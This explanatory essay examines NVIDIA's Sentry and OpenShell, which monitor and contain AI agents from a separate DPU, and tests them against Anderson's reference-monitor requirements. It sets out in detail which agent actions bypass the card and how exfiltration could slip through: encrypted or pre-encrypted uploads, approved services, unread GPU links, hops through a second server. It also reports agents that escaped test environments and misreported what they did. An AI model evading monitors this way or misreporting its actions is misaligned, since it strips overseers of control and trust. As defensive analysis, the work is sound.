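# Monitoring and stopping AI agents from separate hardware: data processing units, and proprietary versus open safety stacks

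## AI agents, data processing units and three tests of an enforcement mechanism

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using tools. The agent's code runs on the main processor and operating system of a server, called the host. Most software that limits what agents may do runs on the same host, so an agent that gained control of the host could also switch off those limits. Hardware-based monitoring moves some of the limits to a second computer between the host and the network. The usual candidate is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card that has its own processor cores, memory and operating system and can inspect and block the server's traffic.

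The leading example is the Open Agent Safety Platform, which the chip company NVIDIA introduced in September 2026. Its two main parts are OpenShell, an open-source program that runs agents inside restricted environments on the host, and Sentry, a watchdog that runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU. Anyone may use OpenShell under a permissive licence, on x86 or Arm processors. Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers at launch, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. The platform raises the questions of whether such hardware can watch an agent and stop it, how much of the answer depends on NVIDIA's own claims, and what customers gain and lose when the layer with final control is proprietary.

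### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces only text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model, in Codex's case through an ordinary web request to a server. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

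In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model returns a call to the "shell" tool with a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and puts the file's text in the next prompt. At this point only the prompts have left the machine, but the file's text has left with them.

Suppose the model's next command uploads the file to a public website. The harness starts the command as a process on the host. That process requests a network connection from the operating system, which passes the data to the network card in packets, and the card transmits them. A remote server receives the file and publishes it. The publication is the outside effect, and nothing done on the host afterwards can reliably undo it.

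### Four places for a control

Someone who wants to prevent that upload can intervene at four points along the way:

- **In the model.** A developer can train the model not to propose such commands, or forbid them in the prompt.
- **In the harness.** The harness can check each tool call before running it, or ask the user for permission.
- **In the host's operating system.** A sandbox, which is a restricted environment on the host that limits what the agent's code can reach, can refuse the connection whatever the harness has allowed.
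- **On separate hardware.** A DPU can drop the packets after they have left the operating system.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* groups the model and the harness together. It calls controls in either one "behavioral" because they change what an agent is likely to attempt, and reserves "infrastructure" for controls that determine what the agent can do. Training may make the model less likely to produce the upload command, but the command still works if the model produces it. Developers often build the harness so that users can modify it and swap its parts, and NVIDIA argues that a layer designed this way cannot reliably guard against being modified.

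NVIDIA sells hardware for the lower layers, so it has a probable reason to favour them, but the argument doesn't depend on NVIDIA, and a version of it is more than fifty years old. It does omit a drawback. The further a control sits from the model, the harder it is for the agent to interfere with, but the less context it has for telling a bad action from a good one. The harness receives the command in plain text with the user's request beside it, whereas a network card receives packets, often encrypted, whose meaning somebody has to reconstruct.

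Separate hardware supplements a sandbox with controls that are independent of the host. An agent that finds a flaw in the operating system may escape its sandbox and gain control of everything else on the machine, including security software. An out-of-band control runs on hardware and software that the monitored host does not control, so it should keep working if the host is compromised. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) calls software boundaries essential and presents Sentry as an additional safeguard outside the agent's reach.

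### What a DPU is, and where the idea came from

An ordinary network card moves packets between a server's memory and a cable under the direction of the host's operating system, and has little control over which packets pass through. A DPU does the same job but also runs its own programs, so it can apply rules to the traffic independently of the host. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does large amounts of arithmetic in parallel, which is why AI models run on it, and has no particular role in controlling network traffic. In NVIDIA's current design, the GPUs run the model, a general-purpose processor runs the agent, and the DPU monitors the connection between them.

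Conventional security software runs on the machine it protects, so an intruder who takes over the machine can disable it. This weakness is uncontroversial, and it is the reason to put security software on such a card. NVIDIA claims that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the policies that a BlueField DPU enforces, because the card operates in its own trusted domain. NVIDIA sells the card, however, and separate processors have bugs too.

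Cloud providers began moving control functions off the host in the 2010s, for reasons unconnected with AI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, many of which may share one physical server, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Early on, the hypervisor and its management software took up as much as 30% of the resources, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020), an account from inside Amazon. AWS started designing a replacement, the Nitro System, in 2012. It moved networking onto a separate card in 2013 and storage in 2014, and by 2017 it had moved the rest of the management functions. The networking card is essentially a network adapter that also applies customers' firewall rules and enforces limits, as the engineering blog Perspectives explains. Performance was a large part of the motive, but security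 also improved because Amazon's administrators lost the all-powerful "root" account and got a narrow set of permitted commands instead. The separation has physical limits, since the cards typically sit in the host's enclosure and share its power supply, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. Nitro is a good precedent for isolating controls on a card but not for judging an AI agent, because applying a firewall rule doesn't involve assessing whether a customer's program is doing what the customer wanted.

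### Anderson's three requirements

The standard for judging an enforcement mechanism comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force. It set out an expert panel's conclusions on how to let people with different security clearances share one computer when some of them might be malicious. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders out. The panel instead assumed an attacker with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs, a description that also fits a misbehaving coding agent.

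The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of authorized uses. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each subject *s* (a user or program) and a column for each object *o* (a file, a device, another program). Each cell M(*s*, *o*) holds the permitted operations, and the monitor lets *s* perform operation *r* on *o* only if *r* is in M(*s*, *o*). The upload described above would go through only if the cell for the coding agent and the website contained "write".

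Anderson attached three requirements to any real mechanism that implements this idea:

1. **It is always invoked.** If some programs can act without a check, then those programs are themselves part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard.
2. **It cannot be tampered with.** An attacker who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
3. **It is small enough to be verified.** Analysts must be able to examine and test it completely, since otherwise nobody knows whether the checks work in all cases.

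The rest of the text applies these tests to Sentry and its alternatives. They are demanding, as the panel showed with a commercial system of its day, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But a program had to call on the operating system to read or write a device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have met the tests either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. On tampering, the panel cited the security teams that had already broken in.

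The same kind of gap exists in current agents. Bolin explained in January 2026 that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so the sandbox is not always invoked. A DPU would have a similar gap if an agent could affect the outside world by any route that does not cross the card.

The panel behind the 1972 report also recommended studying a design that spreads operating-system functions over physically separate machines, which is roughly what a DPU does. Anderson warned that where a manufacturer maintains the software, there is no way to guarantee that nobody has inserted a "trap door", a hidden means of suspending the controls. This is an early form of the objection to a proprietary enforcement layer. Publishing the source code only partly answers the objection, because 300,000 published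 instructions would still have been too many to check.

Verification at this level is possible for small components, though vendors tend to overstate it. In 2020 All Things Distributed claimed that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about a program's behaviour, could show that the Nitro System has no bugs. Slides from AWS (2026) make the narrower claim that one new component has been proven to isolate virtual machines from each other.

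### Detecting, enforcing and choosing the rule

Anderson's requirements concern enforcement, which people easily confuse with two neighbouring jobs.

One of these is detection. A detector raises an alert when it notices something, while an enforcement layer allows or blocks the action. NVIDIA's software for BlueField has separate components for the two jobs. As NVIDIA describes them, Argus reads parts of the host's memory and reports suspicious activity, and Flow enforces rules on network traffic. With inline blocking, the card checks a request before forwarding it, so a forbidden request never leaves. Quarantine cuts off an agent or server only after the system detects a violation, so data may already have left. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent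 within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary. At 800 gigabits a second, the top speed NVIDIA gives for enforcing policies on BlueField-4, up to 100 megabytes could pass in a single millisecond, far more than is needed to send a stolen password.

The other job is deciding what the rules should be. People write these rules in a policy, which says which files, networks, tools and credentials an agent may use. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* separates the specification of who may do what from the reference monitor that enforces it, and Anderson likewise left authorization to "an external authority". Suppose a company allows its coding agent to publish to a code repository, and the agent publishes a file of customer records there. A mechanism that passed all three of Anderson's tests could let this through, because the policy permits it. NVIDIA concedes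 that "policy can still be wrong", and one of the common weaknesses it lists is an approved service through which an agent can move data in unintended ways. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA"), an article on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, likewise says that the operator's policies determine what Sentry allows, and that it remains open whether the system can reliably recognize bad behaviour.

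### Why the question arose in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported within a few weeks of each other that agents had gone beyond their boundaries. Some had reached the open internet from test environments or entered other companies' systems. When NVIDIA (2026) launched its platform on 28 September, it gave these breakouts as the reason for building independent controls, and added that some of the agents had misreported what they did. The agents were running with reduced model safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary commercial agent would do the same. But they show why one might not want to rely on an agent to behave well or to report accurately what it did. On 21 October, NVIDIA presented the combination of OpenShell and Sentry again as the OpenShell Reference Architecture, and said it was available.

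Several kinds of evidence help in judging such a system, and some are stronger than others. Design documents show what NVIDIA intends and claims, but at launch HotHardware found few details to support the promise of containment within milliseconds. Reasoning from the design can identify limits, such as a card's inability to block traffic that never reaches it, but cannot show that the card catches everything it should in the traffic that does. Experiments can measure how often a monitor catches misbehaviour under stated conditions. Even a perfect score would not prove the system secure, because, as Anderson observed, a system's security is still unknown after attackers fail to break it. The incidents show which routes agents have taken, though not what would have happened with a DPU in place. Market evidence helps show whether a customer could later leave NVIDIA, and audit practice helps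 show whether outsiders can check an enforcement layer whose code they may not be free to read.

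## What the design documents describe: NVIDIA's Sentry on BlueField-4

Most of the public detail about Sentry comes from NVIDIA itself, in technical posts, press releases and deployment guides.

### The card and its place in the server

BlueField-4 is closer to a small server than to an ordinary network card. According to NVIDIA, it has a 64-core Grace processor, fast, low-power LPDDR5X memory, an 800-gigabit-per-second network port and a PCIe Gen6 connection to the host. NVIDIA claims it has six times the computing power of the previous model, BlueField-3, four times the memory bandwidth and twice the network bandwidth. NVIDIA does not list the memory capacity with these figures, though it would help readers estimate how large an AI model the card could run to analyse an agent's messages.

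Software on the Grace cores makes the decisions, and dedicated circuits apply them to the traffic. For example, the software might bar a server from contacting a certain address, and the circuits would then drop every packet the server sends there. The 800-gigabit figure is the speed of those circuits. Sentry may read an agent's messages more slowly, because reading a message takes far more work than matching an address.

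The card also runs its own operating system. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025), a deployment guide for the older BlueField-3, instructs administrators to install a version of Ubuntu Linux on the card. The card then appears to the host as a standard network card, and the host cannot access its management functions. Administrators reach those functions through a small separate controller on the card and a dedicated network port, so their commands never pass through the host. NVIDIA says BlueField-4 can also start before the server, set up its network and storage, switch it on and load its operating system over the network, so the rules are in place before any customer's software runs.

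The claim that Sentry is beyond an agent's reach depends on customers keeping the agent off the management network, as well as on the card being separate from the host. The BlueField-3 guide tells administrators to set the same root password on the management controllers of all the cards that the deployment software will manage, so anyone who obtained that password and got onto the management network could presumably reach every one of them. NVIDIA's example puts a firewall in front of this network, and nothing in the guide suggests that an agent could get there from the host.

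The card's software also does poorly on Anderson's test that it be small enough to verify, since the Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of source code. Most security software on a host would fail the same test, so this is no reason to prefer the host. But isolating the card does not ensure that its software is correct, and NVIDIA's documents are mostly about the isolation.

In NVIDIA's design, the agents run on Vera CPUs, and BlueField-4 sits on what NVIDIA calls the only path from the node (one server) to the model. A monitor is useful there because each prompt the harness sends carries much of the context that an ordinary packet filter lacks. The model doesn't have to be NVIDIA's or run on the customer's premises, since a diagram from NVIDIA (2026) shows models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others. However, NVIDIA's description covers only the path to the model, not every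 path out of the server, and an upload to a website doesn't have to use the path to the model.

### One forbidden request, step by step

Suppose a coding agent on a Vera CPU tries to upload an internal file to a public website, which company policy forbids. NVIDIA describes most of what would happen next.

The attempt begins with the model's reply, which contains the upload command and has to cross the card to reach the harness. On the card, the reply passes through DOCA Tower, which NVIDIA describes as Sentry's security gateway and which inspects traffic in both directions. NVIDIA built Tower on Envoy, an open-source proxy (a program that receives traffic on another program's behalf and passes it on). So Sentry could in principle catch the command before the harness receives it, depending partly on the configuration. NVIDIA says that specialized AI models can classify an agent's communications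 either inline or outside the path of the traffic, and only an inline classifier could hold the reply back.

If the reply gets through and the harness starts the upload, the first check on the upload request happens on the host, in OpenShell. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's supervisor runs separately from the agent's sandbox, compares outgoing requests with the policy and controls access to credentials. Normally the supervisor should refuse the upload before the request leaves the host, so Sentry matters most when this check has failed.

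The request then arrives at Tower without OpenShell's approval. Tower is a "transparent" proxy, so the agent doesn't have to be set up to use it and shouldn't be able to avoid it by changing its own settings. The request is probably encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Tower ends the encrypted connection at the card so it can read the request, then checks it against rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that decides whether requests are allowed. The decryption and the use of Open Policy Agent are less certain than the rest, because they come from an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA prints above its post on Sentry with a warning to verify it. Decryption of this kind normally works only if programs on the host accept a certificate from the proxy, and the summary doesn't cover what happens when a program rejects the certificate.

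NVIDIA says Sentry can also verify an agent's identity and its delegated authority, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. Delegated authority is the permission an agent has received from the person or organization it works for. An agent with a valid identity may still lack permission to publish a particular file.

Biometric Update doesn't explain what credential the agent presents to the card or who issues it. The article describes an IBM identity system that can record the person as the subject of an action and the agent as the actor, but IBM connects that system to OpenShell, which runs on the host. If Sentry relied on identities from the host, a compromised host could presumably send false ones.

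The card does have its own source of information. According to the AI-generated summary, Sentry can apply policies based on container hashes. A container is a package holding a program and the files it needs, and a hash is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. A matching hash is good evidence of which software is running, but it can't show who the software is working for. Two copies of the same agent would have the same hash even if one worked for the payroll department and the other for marketing.

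Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that Sentry's policy applies "zero-trust" rules to data, tools, programming interfaces and services, meaning that Sentry doesn't accept a request just because of where the request came from. Here the decision is easy because the public website is not on the list of permitted destinations, but it would be much harder if the agent had chosen an approved site.

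Sentry can now block the request or quarantine the agent. Hardwareluxx describes the options as blocking access or interrupting the agent's communication. NVIDIA goes further in its October press release, saying that Sentry "quarantines and stops" the agent, but it doesn't define either word there. The card can plausibly cut an agent off from its model, which would halt the loop because the harness gets each new instruction from the model. But a process that the agent had already started could continue without the model, and NVIDIA says that Sentry can read the host's memory but does not say that it can end processes.

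The release also doesn't specify whether quarantine would cut off one container or a whole server with every agent on it. The difference would matter to customers because a single rack can run more than 11,000 agent environments at once, according to a figure NVIDIA cites. An operator would hesitate to let the card quarantine agents automatically if stopping one meant disconnecting hundreds of well-behaved ones.

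Finally, Sentry writes a record. NVIDIA promises "tamper-evident traceability", meaning that any later change to the record would leave signs. According to the AI-generated summary, the records stay on BlueField-4 and the card's data comes with attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which firmware and software it has loaded. The summary doesn't name the method that makes tampering evident. Even a good method would show only that nobody had changed the entries, not that Sentry had detected everything worth recording or judged the upload correctly.

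### Argus, Flow and Vault

Sentry is built from DOCA, NVIDIA's software framework for programming BlueField cards. Besides Tower, the relevant DOCA components are Argus, Flow and Vault.

Argus reads the host's memory through direct memory access, a standard mechanism that lets a card read a computer's memory without involving the computer's processor. Raw memory is only a long series of numbers, so Argus has to locate the operating system's lists of running programs. NVIDIA says Argus identifies the host's Linux kernel version and applies a map of that version's data structures. It can then determine which processes are running, which files they have opened and which network connections they have made. This requires no extra software on the host, and NVIDIA says it doesn't disturb the AI workload.

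According to the BlueField-3 guide, Argus reports the number, name, attributes and status of each new process when it starts. For a reverse shell, a connection through which a program on the server gives an outsider control of a command line, it reports the process, the addresses at both ends and the number of bytes transferred. It also computes hashes of running programs and the code libraries they have loaded, so an operator can tell whether someone has replaced an approved program with a modified one.

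Argus identifies suspicious activity by comparing this activity with a profile of normal behaviour. It builds the profile from containers started from the same image, or template, because these are supposed to behave alike. It classifies deviations as either "events", which give operators background, or "alerts", which call for investigation or a response.

The method suits a server that does one thing all day much better than it suits a coding agent. NVIDIA lists running a Bash shell, the usual Linux command line, among the anomalies that Argus can detect. An unexpected shell is a strong sign of trouble on a machine that only serves a model, but a coding agent such as Codex opens shells as part of its normal work. An operator would have to relax the rule for such agents, and would then need to tell harmful commands from harmless ones run in the same approved shell. A list of processes gives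 only limited help with that.

A smaller uncertainty is whether Argus can inspect a Windows host the way it inspects a Linux one. IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) reports that in October NVIDIA listed Microsoft Windows among the systems its reference architecture runs on. But that listing covers the architecture as a whole, and NVIDIA explains how Argus works in terms of Linux kernels.

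Flow programs the card's packet-handling circuits with rules that sort traffic and allow or refuse it. These rules can keep one customer's servers from contacting another's. Unlike Argus, Flow doesn't look for suspicious behaviour. In the upload example, a Flow rule could block the website's address without reading the file. WWT, which installs such systems, calls the Ethernet traffic between racks the primary place of enforcement and notes that traffic between GPUs inside a rack doesn't cross a DPU.

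Vault intervenes earlier. It is meant to ensure that only authorized workloads can reach the right files with the right permissions, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX*. If the coding agent didn't need the internal file for its work, Vault could block it from reading the file from shared storage, and there would be nothing to upload. This is in some ways the most attractive control because nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour. But Vault can't help when the agent needs the file for legitimate work and then sends it to the wrong place.

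Sources disagree about which kinds of storage BlueField-4 protects. NVIDIA says it enforces policies for both file storage and object storage, which is common for large data sets and lets programs fetch items by an identifier instead of a folder path. Lockwood, a storage engineer, says the protection on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 storage platform is strictly limited to files because it depends on a file-sharing mechanism called virtio-fs. He concludes that MinIO, a widely used object store, is incompatible with it. Lockwood has an interest in the platform, as he discloses that he helped create the storage company VAST's design for it. But his account is more specific than NVIDIA's general statement and therefore more informative, and a customer with data in an object store would want the question settled.

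Detection also has to change the rules before it can stop anything, and some of that work happens away from the card. NVIDIA describes sending data from BlueField to GPU systems, where AI models analyse it and the results can alter the card's policies. In the VAST design that Lockwood outlines, VAST's policy software delegates part of the enforcement to BlueField and connects to CrowdStrike's Falcon security platform, so that the rules can change with the agent's behaviour. These arrangements provide more computing power and information than the card has by itself, but they also add delay and give an attacker another system to target.

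### BlueField Astra and the other network cards

An AI server usually has several network cards. If a DPU controlled only one of them, traffic could bypass it through the others, which would violate Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. NVIDIA addresses this problem with BlueField Astra in its Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, the racks of GPUs that train and run models. The name is unrelated to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

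These systems have two networks. BlueField-4 handles the "north-south" network, which connects a server to users, storage and the outside world. Separate cards called ConnectX-9 handle the much faster "east-west" network, which connects GPUs in different servers. Many customers rent a whole physical server, known as bare metal, and so control its operating system. NVIDIA explains that software on that operating system conventionally configures the network cards too. A customer, or an intruder or agent that had taken over the host, could then change the settings meant to confine them.

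Astra takes that control away from the host. Each ConnectX-9 card has a dedicated connection to BlueField-4 that carries all configuration commands. The cloud provider sends a policy to the DPU through the DPU's own management port, and the DPU installs it on the ConnectX-9 cards, which enforce it in hardware. The host can still send and receive data through the cards but cannot view or change their configuration. NVIDIA says this gives the DPU control of all network traffic into and out of a compute node for the first time.

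In that claim, "controls" means that BlueField-4 decides which connections the other cards may make. By NVIDIA's figures, each compute tray has one path of 800 gigabits a second through BlueField-4 and four paths of 1.6 terabits a second each through the east-west cards, so about 89% of the total capacity of 7.2 terabits a second bypasses BlueField-4. NVIDIA presents this as an advantage, since sending everything through the DPU would create a bottleneck, but it also means that Tower can't read the messages that bypass the DPU.

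It is also uncertain how much Astra does to contain agents. NVIDIA introduced it as part of the NVL72 compute tray, which holds the GPUs, but the agents in NVIDIA's design run on Vera CPUs. NVIDIA says in its account of DOCA security that the Vera CPU trays also contain BlueField-4 processors. That puts a DPU in the machines where agents run, but it doesn't show that the DPU controls any other network card in those machines. The benefit is clearer for customers who rent GPU servers, because Astra stops a tenant from rewriting the network rules that separate it from other tenants.

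### The speed claims

NVIDIA makes two prominent claims about speed. The first is that Sentry quarantines and stops a straying agent "in milliseconds". NVIDIA gives no exact number, offers no comparison and describes no test. Its documents also differ on the starting point. In the press release, the trigger is the agent's attempt to leave its software boundary, but in the AI-generated summary above an October NVIDIA post, it is Sentry's detection of a violation. The two would be the same only if Sentry detected the attempt immediately.

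NVIDIA's second claim, which unlike the first includes a comparison, is that DOCA can detect threats "up to 1,000x faster" than "software-only agentless approaches". GamesBeat gives the alternative as existing agentless runtime solutions. In security, an agent is a monitoring program installed on the machine it protects, not an AI agent. An agentless tool works from outside the machine, for instance by scanning copies of a server's disk at intervals.

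NVIDIA doesn't name the competing product or give any measurements, so we can't tell from the ratio how fast Argus is. If the slower tool took an hour to notice a threat, a thousandfold improvement would cut that to 3.6 seconds, in which an agent could still do a good deal. If it took one second, Argus would take a millisecond. The comparison also favours Argus, because the obvious alternative is security software installed on the host, which can watch processes as they start. NVIDIA's argument against that software, that an intruder can disable it, is sound but has no bearing on speed.

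Neither claim includes an error rate. A very fast detector could still miss most harmful actions or interrupt a large share of legitimate ones. A company deciding whether to let Sentry cut off agents automatically would probably care more about the number of false alarms per day than about whether the response takes two milliseconds or twenty.

In October NVIDIA added a third figure, that Sentry "boosts agent capacity by up to 20%", according to IT-Online. This is probably because moving work to the card frees the host's processor to run more agents. If so, the figure compares Sentry with similar monitoring on the host, and a server with no such monitoring might gain nothing. This is a guess, because the announcement gives no baseline.

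### Reference design or product

A reference design is a plan that customers and manufacturers can follow to combine components into their own systems. NVIDIA presented Sentry this way at the September launch. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes Sentry as part of the platform's reference system design and says it requires supported hardware. Biometric Update calls it optional. NVIDIA describes the whole platform as "an open reference system design". Here "open" refers to the combination of parts, and doesn't mean that each part has public source code.

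By its GTC Berlin event on 21 October, NVIDIA was describing Sentry more like a product. The announcement called it a "unified security software framework", and NVIDIA features it on the product page for DOCA. In a post last revised on 5 November, NVIDIA also pointed readers to documentation for a "Secure Agent Workspace" reference design. NVIDIA described the architecture as available, but that does not establish that customers can order, install and run a finished copy of Sentry. The summary above NVIDIA's post on Sentry suggests experimenting with DOCA's libraries and microservices as a next step. OpenShell, by comparison, has a version number, 0.1.0, and a public code repository.

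The October coverage by IT-Online includes no price, version number or independent test for Sentry. The adversarial experiment that accompanied the September launch tested OpenShell. The October material includes an outside measurement by the cloud company CoreWeave, which found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on a Vera CPU as on a leading x86 processor. That result concerns CPU speed and doesn't show whether the DPU can contain anything. As of those announcements, the claim that Sentry can stop an agent rested on NVIDIA's description of the design.

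The lists of partners do little to change this. NVIDIA counted more than 100 organizations working with the platform's technologies at launch, and in October the banks BBVA and Santander were working with it to "explore" the architecture. Reports differ on whether Scale AI, which supplies AI systems to businesses and governments, was already using the reference design. Its chief executive said that it was, in a statement quoted by Help Net Security, while Biometric Update reported that the company was working toward an integration. Customers can also adopt the platform in pieces. NVIDIA says the October architecture extends to desktop machines such as DGX Spark and to the major clouds, but it ties Sentry specifically to BlueField, so an organization on the list may be running OpenShell with no separate hardware monitoring it.

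## What follows from the design: which actions a DPU can see and stop

Some limits on a DPU follow from its place in the server and would apply to any maker's card. Anyone can work them out from NVIDIA's published design, but the result is analysis, not measurement. The examples below assume figures where NVIDIA has published none.

### Which actions cross the card

An agent's actions can take several routes, and BlueField-4 sits on only some of them.

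| Route | Does it cross BlueField-4? | What the card can do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the AI model | Yes | Block them, and read them if it can decrypt them |
| Requests to websites and outside services | Yes, if they use the north-south network | The same |
| Files on shared storage | Yes | Allow or refuse access, if the storage uses a supported interface |
| Ethernet traffic between GPU servers | No, it uses ConnectX-9 cards | Set rules about which machines may connect |
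| InfiniBand traffic | No, it uses ConnectX-9 cards | Learn something about it from the host's memory |
| NVLink traffic | No | Nothing directly |
| Actions inside the host | No | Learn about processes, open files and connections from the host's memory |

Some operators use InfiniBand instead of Ethernet to train large models, and NVLink is NVIDIA's direct link between the GPUs in a rack. WWT reports that traffic on neither one passes through BlueField-4. It also claims that all Ethernet traffic between racks passes through a BlueField-4. NVIDIA's account of the ConnectX-9 cards contradicts this claim, and is probably right because NVIDIA designed the system.

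The last row matters most for agents. A coding agent can delete a database on the host's disk, change another program's settings or leave a message for a second agent on the same server, all without sending a packet. Argus, which reads the host's memory, might show which process had the database open. But according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it extracts information only from the kernel's own data structures, a limit NVIDIA presents as a reassurance about privacy. Argus therefore doesn't read the text an agent is working on, so an operator might learn that a process had opened the database but not what it did there.

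Disks are a partial exception. According to WWT, BlueField-4 can present itself to the host as a disk while the data is stored elsewhere on the network. When the host deletes a file from such a disk, the deletion passes through the card, but only as changes to numbered blocks of data. The card would have to reconstruct the file system to identify the deleted file.

Other actions happen on remote machines that the card can't control. Some AI companies run tools such as web search on their own servers, so a customer's DPU can see only the conversation that comes back. If an agent starts a job on a rented cloud machine, the DPU can block the request that starts the job but can't stop the job once it is running.

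### The 11% figure, and rules for unread links

Only about 11% of a GPU tray's bandwidth (0.8 of 7.2 terabits a second) passes through BlueField-4, but this figure measures link capacity, not the share of agents' actions that Sentry can see. Most of that capacity is there so that GPUs can exchange numbers while they train or run models, and an agent on a Vera CPU would rarely need it. Even a card that carried all 7.2 terabits a second would not detect a deletion inside the host.

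The unread links matter if an agent takes control of a GPU server. The agent could send a file over the east-west network to a second server and upload it from there. The upload would then cross the second server's DPU, if that server has one, as a request from a different machine, perhaps one with permission to publish files. The protection at the outer boundary therefore depends on the weakest policy on any server with an outside connection.

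BlueField-4 can still restrict links whose traffic it doesn't read. Under BlueField Astra, the DPU sets the rules that the ConnectX-9 cards apply. According to NVIDIA, it also receives measurements of the traffic and can update the rules in response. These rules can separate one customer's servers from another's or cut off a server altogether. But two servers working on the same training job must exchange data, and a rule that allows this will also let a stolen file through.

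### What encryption hides

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS. According to NVIDIA's documentation for an older BlueField, TLS prevents outsiders from reading the traffic or altering it unnoticed, and lets each program verify the identity of the other. A network card between the two ends counts as an outsider. If a coding agent uploaded an internal file to a website, the card could see the site's IP address, the time, the amount of data and usually the site's name, but not the page the agent contacted or the file's contents.

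A DPU can enforce a list of permitted sites without decrypting an agent's traffic. But if the agent is allowed to publish code to a repository, it could send customer records there instead, and the two encrypted uploads can look the same. The DPU needs the unencrypted text to tell them apart.

The host could give the card the keys to each connection, but then the card would depend on the machine it is supposed to check. A compromised host could withhold the keys, and the card could then only block the traffic or let it through unread.

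A proxy on the card, which NVIDIA's Tower appears to use, is more independent. It answers the agent's program in place of the website, using its own certificate, then checks the request and sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection. But some programs accept only one certificate for a given site, so the operator has to exempt them from inspection or do without them.

A third option is for the card to encrypt the data. NVIDIA's *DOCA PSP Gateway Application Guide* describes a sample application in which the host passes unencrypted data to the card, which encrypts it before sending it to another machine. This encryption doesn't hide the data from the card. But both machines have to take part, so it wouldn't help with an upload to a public website. NVIDIA also supports the application only at an "alpha" level.

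A DPU can also be placed in front of the tool instead of the agent. Slides from the Linux networking conference Netdev describe a card that protects servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Agents connect to the card over an encrypted link. The card rejects invalid requests and forwards valid ones, unencrypted, to the tool over an isolated network. The tool's owner can put the tool's genuine certificate on the card, so the agent's program accepts the connection. A company can do this for its own databases but not for other people's websites.

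None of these methods helps much if the agent encrypts the file before uploading it. The proxy could remove the TLS encryption, but the file itself would still be encrypted. The proxy could block everything it can't read, but then it would also block encrypted backups and password-protected archives that people have good reasons to send.

### The cost of reading messages

Decryption uses some of the card's processing power. Tetrate, which sells software based on Envoy (the proxy underlying Tower), tested Envoy on the 16 processor cores of a BlueField-3. Its *Doubling Envoy throughput on NVIDIA BlueField 3* reports that throughput doubled when the encryption arithmetic was moved from the cores to dedicated circuits. This suggests that encryption had been taking up about half of the cores' processing time, although the two set-ups also used different encryption libraries.

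Decryption is unlikely to be the bottleneck for agents' conversations. If each of the 11,000 agent environments that NVIDIA says a rack can run sent an 800-kilobyte prompt every five seconds, the whole rack would send about 14 gigabits a second, and one BlueField-4 can carry 800 gigabits a second.

Understanding the text is harder. If each of those steps adds 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) of new material, an AI classifier would have to process 2.2 million tokens a second to keep up. This may be one reason NVIDIA proposes sending some of the analysis to GPU systems. An operator could also use the AI classifier only for requests that simpler rules can't settle.

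### Files that arrive by another interface

The card can apply a rule about a file only if the request identifies the file. Requests made through virtio-fs, which Vault depends on, identify the file. Requests to a disk give only block numbers, and requests to an object store are usually web requests, which Vault doesn't handle, according to Lockwood.

NVIDIA claims to cover objects too, but it assigns files to Vault and networks to Flow and names no component for objects. Tower might be able to cover them, since it is a proxy and proxies read web requests. Either way, an operator who uses Vault to protect a folder has to make sure that the agent can't fetch the same data from an object store or a disk image.

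### How much can leave before a quarantine

The time an agent has to send data before a quarantine takes effect is

exposure time = detection time + decision time + enforcement time.

Detection time runs from the forbidden action until the monitor detects it. Decision time runs from detection until a person or an automated system orders a response, and enforcement time runs from that order until the response takes effect. The exposure time is the sum of all three, and the most data that can escape is the exposure time multiplied by the speed of the link.

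NVIDIA gives no exact response time, so this estimate assumes two milliseconds for detection, two for the decision and one for enforcement. At 800 gigabits a second, up to 500 megabytes could pass in those five milliseconds. Inline blocking would let none of that data through if the check recognized the request.

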